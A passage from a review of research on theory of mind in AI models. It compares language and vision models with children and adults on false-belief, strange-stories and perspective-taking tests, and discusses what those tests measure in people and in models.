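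In some studies, 15-month-old infants looked at a scene as if they expected a person to act on a false belief, years before most children can answer the Sally-Anne question. Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) explain in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (not the 2025 survey of the same name) that some psychologists reconcile these findings by proposing a fast, basic system that develops early and a slower, more flexible one that develops later. Others doubt that the infants were tracking beliefs at all.

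This contrast is hard to test in language models because researchers usually ask them direct questions, which engage the slow system in people. Turning off a model's written reasoning makes it answer faster, but it is still answering a direct question. The infant benchmark is closer to the studies of fast mindreading because it measures a network's surprise instead of its answers to questions.

### Comparisons with children

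Van Duijn and colleagues gave 11 language models the same written tests as 73 children at two schools in the Netherlands. The younger children, aged 7 and 8, took first- and second-order Sally-Anne tests and the Strange Stories test. The older children, aged 9 and 10, took the Imposing Memory test, which has questions about increasingly nested mental states and about equally complicated facts. The models date from spring 2023 or earlier, so their scores don't describe current models.

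GPT-4 scored well above the children overall, but none of the four models without instruction training reached the children's level. Part of the higher-scoring models' advantage was in reading and writing, because the children had to read the story on a screen and type their answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the children averaged a surprisingly low 0.45 on the first-order Sally-Anne test, which most children pass at half their age when an experimenter acts it out with dolls. They earned one point for the right place and up to two more for explaining it, so a child who knew where Sally would look but typed no reason scored only 0.33.

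How scores change with difficulty is more informative than the scores themselves. The strange stories range from a simple lie to a double bluff, and the children did worse as the stories got harder. The models' scores fell less, so all but the smallest model overtook the children at some point. On the Imposing Memory test, the children's scores dropped at the second level of nesting and stayed low. GPT-4's scores stayed high throughout, and those of Flan-T5, a small model, tended to rise.

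The models did worse on Sally-Anne stories, which are easy for people, than on the strange stories. When Van Duijn and colleagues replaced the second-order story with an entirely new one of the same kind, even GPT-4 scored below the children. They suggest that books and online forums are full of irony, jokes and misunderstandings, which would help with the strange stories, but give models less practice in following what people do and see in a particular place.

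*CoMMET* allows a similar check on newer models. Its developers took 39 stories from the children's booklet, had Gemini 3 Pro write more stories of each kind with pictures, and corrected or removed the faulty ones. The final set has 591 stories and 1,973 questions. After each answer, the model receives feedback, much as an experimenter might give a child. A story counts as solved only if the model answers every question about it correctly. The table covers some of the 463 stories whose text contains all the necessary information, presented with their pictures.

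| Main subject of the story | LLaMA-3.2-11B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | 97.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Emotion | 85.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Belief | 63.8% | 92.4% | 94.3% | 92.4% |
| Intention | 19.0% | 54.8% | 73.8% | 95.2% |
| Moral judgement, belief and knowledge | 7.1% | 58.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Belief and desire together | 23.8% | 38.1% | 71.4% | 66.7% |

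Desires were easier than beliefs for all four models, as they are for children, and second-order stories that combine the two were among the hardest. But the scoring rule produces some of this pattern. A model that answers each question correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, will get every question right in 90% of stories with two questions and 77% of stories with five. The desire stories have two questions, while the example about Leo and his robot has five. To compare difficulty fairly, researchers would need to score the questions separately.

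LLaMA-3.2-11B solved 4.55% of the sarcasm stories. Its combined score on sarcastic and sincere remarks was close to half, so it must have solved nearly all the sincere ones. Taking every remark literally, as many schoolchildren still do, would produce this result.

Stronger models also made revealing errors. In Leo's story, his mother doesn't hear that he now wants the robot. When she says that the toy he asked for was sold out, he thinks she means the robot, so he is surprised to find it in the bag. The most common wrong explanation was that Leo believed his mother didn't know he had changed his mind. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all made this mistake, attributing to Leo something only the reader knows, as young children do with Sally.

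In another story, Marie asks her father for the big cookie. He can see only the small and medium ones from where he stands, so he will think she means the medium one. Most models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered that he would pack the largest. When told that he had packed the medium cookie, they explained that the largest might be too much for a snack. LLaMA-4-Maverick chose the right cookie but explained that Marie's mother had said to take the middle one, an instruction nobody in the story gives.

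Models also often failed the last question of the diverse belief stories. In these stories, a child looks for something in one of two places and doesn't find it, and the model is asked where it really is. Some models named a third place or replied that nobody could tell. *CoMMET* presents these answers as a failure to distinguish belief from reality. They could equally reflect a failure to rule out one of two options, or caution about whether the child had searched properly. Diverse beliefs come early on the children's scale, so it would help to know how children answer the same question.

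*CoMMET* doesn't show how closely models match human social cognition because it includes no scores from children or adults. Researchers have published children's answers to the original booklet, so models could be compared with children directly on those stories. Gemini 3 Pro's top score should be treated with some caution, because the model wrote the new stories and a smaller Gemini model did the first round of marking, which people then checked. Gemini 3 Pro also did best on the 31 original stories that need no picture, solving 29 to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 28.

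### Intentions without perspectives

Models differ most clearly from the order in which humans develop these abilities when it comes to perspective-taking. In a later version of their study, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) discuss the implications of finding that models could read intentions but tended to describe their own view when asked for a doll's, as four-year-olds do in the Three Mountain task. GPT-4o, for example, judged intentions almost as accurately as adults but still made this preschooler's error, which would be unusual in a person.

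How unusual it is for models to do better on intentions than on perspective-taking depends on what counts as understanding an intention. Gao and colleagues consider it a later achievement than level-2 perspective-taking, and they tested it with questions about ambiguous social situations. But infants of about a year already distinguish intentional actions from accidental ones. The intention questions also used pictures of everyday scenes, while the perspective questions used a laboratory-style arrangement, and models have probably seen far more everyday scenes in training.

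*Do Vision Language Models infer human intention without visual perspective-taking?* deals with this problem by building questions at five levels from a single real-world image. Across more than 2,200 questions, the 61 models tested followed the expected human order except at level-2 perspective-taking. The difference between everyday scenes and dolls therefore does not seem to be the only cause of the exception.

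Gao and colleagues interpret their result as evidence about how the models arrive at their answers. Working out another person's view seems to require mentally rotating a model of the scene, which they associate with simulation. Inferring intentions may need only general knowledge about how people behave, which they associate with theory-theory. On this reading, the models have general knowledge about behavior but can't simulate another person's view.

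This conclusion depends on how one distinguishes theory from simulation. Hu, Sosa and Ullman define a theory-like process as one that takes a model of how mental states cause actions and runs it in reverse, as inverse planning does. By that definition, theory-theory also needs an internal model, and general knowledge about behaviour would not be enough. An inverse planner arguably uses both theory and simulation, since it applies a theory of action by simulating what someone with a certain goal would do. A model's failure to rotate a scene shows weak spatial reasoning, but not which account describes how it reads intentions.

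### Comparisons with people's judgements

Many social questions have no single right answer, but researchers can still compare a model's judgements with people's. Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues did this in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2025), using pictures from earlier psychology experiments.

In one task, a red figure tries to reach a star within ten moves while a blue figure pushes or pulls boxes. The model judges whether the blue figure is trying to help or hinder the red one, and whether the red one would have succeeded alone. The researchers used a regression coefficient to measure how well the model's judgements agreed with people's. The coefficient is around 0 when two sets of judgements are unrelated. For the human baseline, they compared individual people's judgements with the group average.

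| Judgement | People | Otter | GPT-4V | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help or hinder? | 0.93 | 0.19 | not above 0.19 | −0.25 |
| Would red have succeeded alone? | 0.83 | −0.40 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

In another task, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to collect packages, and the route reveals how tiring each terrain is and how much the astronaut wants each package. A long detour around a swamp would suggest crossing it is tiring. The best model's coefficient was 0.39 for how much the astronaut wants the packages and 0.16 for how tiring the terrain is.

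None of the five models came close to matching people, partly because of poor vision. Even the larger models often miscounted the boxes in the help-or-hinder pictures, which never had more than three. Each picture also had to show a whole series of movements at once. GPT-4V dates from 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from 2024. SIMPLE, the inverse planner with a physics engine, later came much closer to people's judgements of similar shapes, so a machine can match such judgements fairly well given the right structure and reliable positions for the shapes.

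In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025) tried to train video models to match human social perception. They showed 245 people three-second clips of two people interacting, three clips at a time, and asked them to focus on what the people were doing and pick the odd one out. The 49,484 choices show which of the 250 clips people see as similar. For example, if someone picks a clip of an argument as the odd one out from two clips of people comforting each other, the two comforting clips count as similar.

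To compare a video model with people, the researchers measured the distances between the lists of numbers that the model computes for different clips. They then checked whether people also found the closer clips more similar, using the squared correlation, *R*², over all the pairs of test clips that people had judged.

They also used the choices for training. Let A and B be the clips that someone kept together and C the odd one out. If *d* is the distance between two clips, one part of the training score is

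loss = max{0, *d*(A, B) − *d*(A, C) + 0.2}.

Training moves the clips until C is at least 0.2 further from A than B is. If A is 0.5 from B and 0.6 from C, the gap is 0.1 too small, so the loss is 0.1. A second part of the loss makes the distances across a batch of 24 clips correlate with people's similarity judgements. Training changed less than 2% of each model's parameters.

| What predicts people's judgements of 50 new clips | *R*² |
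|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 (small version) before training | 0.058 |
| Best of the other video models without this training | 0.124 |
| A language model that reads one-sentence captions | 0.134 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 trained to copy the language model's similarities | 0.123 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 trained on people's choices | 0.165 |
| V-JEPA 2 (larger) trained on people's choices | 0.172 |
| Estimated limit, from comparing two halves of the human data | 0.213 |

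Before training, short captions predicted people's judgements better than any video model did, although the participants had not seen the captions. After training on people's choices, the video model predicted the judgements better than the captions did. Training on the similarities between captions did not have this effect, so people's choices contain information about social scenes that the captions leave out. Training on people's choices also made it easier to recover from the model's representations how positive, intense and unequal an interaction was, though the training data had no labels for these qualities.

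Garcia and Isik conclude that general training on video had already given the models much of the necessary information, and that a small amount of human data made it usable. The experiments on attention heads suggested something similar about general training. The human data are curated but contain no mental-state labels, because participants only said which clip was different.

However, the results cover less than theory of mind, because participants judged what people were doing, and two clips can look alike even if the people in them have different beliefs. The limit of 0.213 is low because the human data for the test clips are sparse. The 368 test triplets contain 637 different pairs, so each pair appears in fewer than two triplets on average. Reaching 81% of that limit shows agreement only with the part of people's judgements that these data can measure. The participants were mostly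 American students, with a mean age of 19.5.

The training did carry over to PHASE, the animations of moving shapes that Ying and colleagues used for SIMPLE. With the trained V-JEPA 2.1, a simple classifier correctly identified 81% of the interactions in 100 test animations, compared with 55% before this training and about 83% agreement among people. Garcia and Isik call this zero-shot transfer, but the classifier was trained on 400 other labelled PHASE animations.

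Other researchers have fine-tuned video models on brain scans of people, an approach that Garcia and Isik consider too expensive to use on a large scale. A match with brain activity would be evidence that a model and a person represent similar things about a scene, but it would not show that they arrive at those representations in the same way. A high score on a test from brain research is weaker evidence still, because it shows only that the model's answers were right. Hu, Sosa and Ullman cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4, after seeing a few examples, answered every question correctly about the stories that neuroscientists use to locate theory of mind in the brain.

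### What the tests measure in people

These comparisons all assume that the human tests measure theory of mind in humans. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* explains why people's scores on different tests should correlate. Someone who sees where an object is believes it is there, looks there if they want it, and is disappointed if it is gone. Perception, belief, desire and emotion are all parts of one explanation, so a person who is good at reasoning about one of them should tend to be good at reasoning about the others.

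Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave preschoolers, schoolchildren and adults a varied set of theory of mind tests. At every age, doing well on one test hardly predicted doing well on another, although scores varied widely on all of them.

Yeung and colleagues reviewed 273 studies that had used 75 measures with adults. They found values for 93 correlations between measures, and 63 of these were above 0.19, their threshold for a relationship. This standard is generous because a correlation of 0.19 means that one measure accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the other, and because they counted the highest correlation when a study reported several for the same pair of measures.

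Unreliable tests could explain some of the disagreement. If *r* is the observed correlation between two tests, and *a* and *b* are their reliabilities (how consistently each measures whatever it measures), the correlation without measurement error would be about

*r* / √(*a* × *b*).

If two tests have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 and an observed correlation of 0.25, correcting for unreliability raises the correlation to 0.39. When Yeung and colleagues applied this correction to the eight most popular tests, 21 of 27 correlations passed the threshold, up from 18. So better measurement would raise the correlations between tests, but probably not enough to treat the tests as interchangeable.

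Scores on different tests may also correlate for reasons unrelated to understanding minds. *Predictive context biases binocular rivalry in children and adults* compared a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes with the strange stories test. The correlation was 0.42 for stories about mental states and 0.35 for control stories about physical events, so most of it could come from general abilities such as vocabulary or attention. Dowker and Frye (2025), in *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II*, note that researchers still debate whether theory of mind is a single ability.

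Gao and colleagues found almost no correlation across models between reading intentions and taking perspectives, and regarded the two abilities as largely independent. But people's scores on different tests are often nearly unrelated too, so the lack of correlation doesn't by itself show that models differ from people. The models all scored low on perspective-taking, which is better evidence of a difference.

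Many of the tests are also too easy to show much about adults. Yeung and colleagues found ceiling effects, meaning average scores above 85% on at least part of a test, in about half of the measures with enough information to tell. Adults averaged 87% on the strange stories test and 86% on a common faux pas test. Researchers designed many of these tests to detect differences between children of different ages or between clinical groups. A model that matches adults on one of them has reached a level that nearly all adults reach, and the test can't distinguish ordinary social understanding from exceptional.

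### What they measure in a model

A test that is valid for children can measure something else in a model. Van Duijn and colleagues call the human tests "quick probes". Asking a child about Sally takes a minute, and the answer is informative because decades of research have linked such answers to how children get on in real life. Nobody has established the same links for models, so we can't assume that a model that passes also has the other abilities that children who pass usually have.

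Hu, Sosa and Ullman use the mirror test to illustrate the problem. In this test, an animal or child sees itself in a mirror with a red dot on its forehead, and touching the dot on its own forehead counts as evidence that it recognizes itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would pass without recognizing itself, but this wouldn't make the test worthless for children, who have no such program.

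A model can pass a theory-of-mind test without tracking what anyone believes. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually in kitchens. Companies can also update a model after someone publishes its failures. If the update teaches the model only those examples, its score rises but its method stays the same. Hu, Sosa and Ullman therefore recommend using open models that stay fixed.

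The same tests can also underestimate a model. Turning a puppet show into text changes what stands out. Someone watching Sam pick up a transparent bag of popcorn wouldn't think about whether she can smell it. If the story states that she can't smell or taste the contents, a reader may suspect that these details matter and that Sam has to rely on the label. A wrong answer may then come from a reasonable guess about why the writer included them. As researchers make tests longer and trickier to challenge better models, the tests also depend more on memory, vocabulary and knowledge of physics.

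Hu, Sosa and Ullman suggest designing tests around the computation being tested instead of around famous experiments. In one of their examples, the AGENT benchmark, a model might learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. The test then shows a character going through a hole in a barrier instead of around it. Both scenes rely on the principle that people avoid needless effort, so a model that has learned only about bridges should fail.

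### When a different route is good enough

One can argue that the process doesn't matter if the answers are right. We accept a calculator's answers even though it multiplies differently from a schoolchild. People don't always work things out either. They memorize many multiplication results, and Ying and colleagues suspect that they often use quick rules to understand a scene. Psychologists also haven't agreed on what the human process is, so if we required models to copy it, nobody could check whether they did.

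This reply is convincing as long as the other route works wherever people will rely on it. A multiplication table, for example, can replace multiplication only for the numbers it lists. Process matters because knowing it helps predict what a model will do in untested situations. Good evidence that a model copes with many kinds of new situations would also help with that prediction, though it wouldn't show that the model thinks as people do.

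How closely a model needs to match people also depends on its use. A household robot that fetches things needs to work out what Emily wants, but it gains nothing from making the same mistakes as a human helper. Where a wrong inference could harm someone, as in emotional support, Hu, Sosa and Ullman accept that a model may have to meet the strictest standard, which includes complicated and misleading cases. Human performance could then be too low a target, since people fail many of those cases.

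Other uses require a model to predict human errors. An assistant that drafts instructions, for example, should foresee where readers will go wrong. Even adults sometimes forget that another person can't see what they see. If two people are working from opposite sides of a shelf, a good assistant would expect one of them to ask for "the small one" without noticing that the other can see a smaller one. An assistant that assumes people reason perfectly would miss this. The same applies to second-order questions in general. To predict what Anne thinks about Sally, a model has to predict Anne's mistakes as well as her correct inferences.

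Researchers who use models in place of human participants also need the models to reproduce the disagreement within the population they are studying. If 60% of people think a remark was sarcastic and 40% think it was sincere, a model that always answers "sarcastic" gives the majority's answer but misrepresents the group. Garcia and Isik warn that their models may have learned participants' cultural assumptions and biases along with their social perception. That would be an advantage when simulating American students but a fault in an assistant that people use all over the world.
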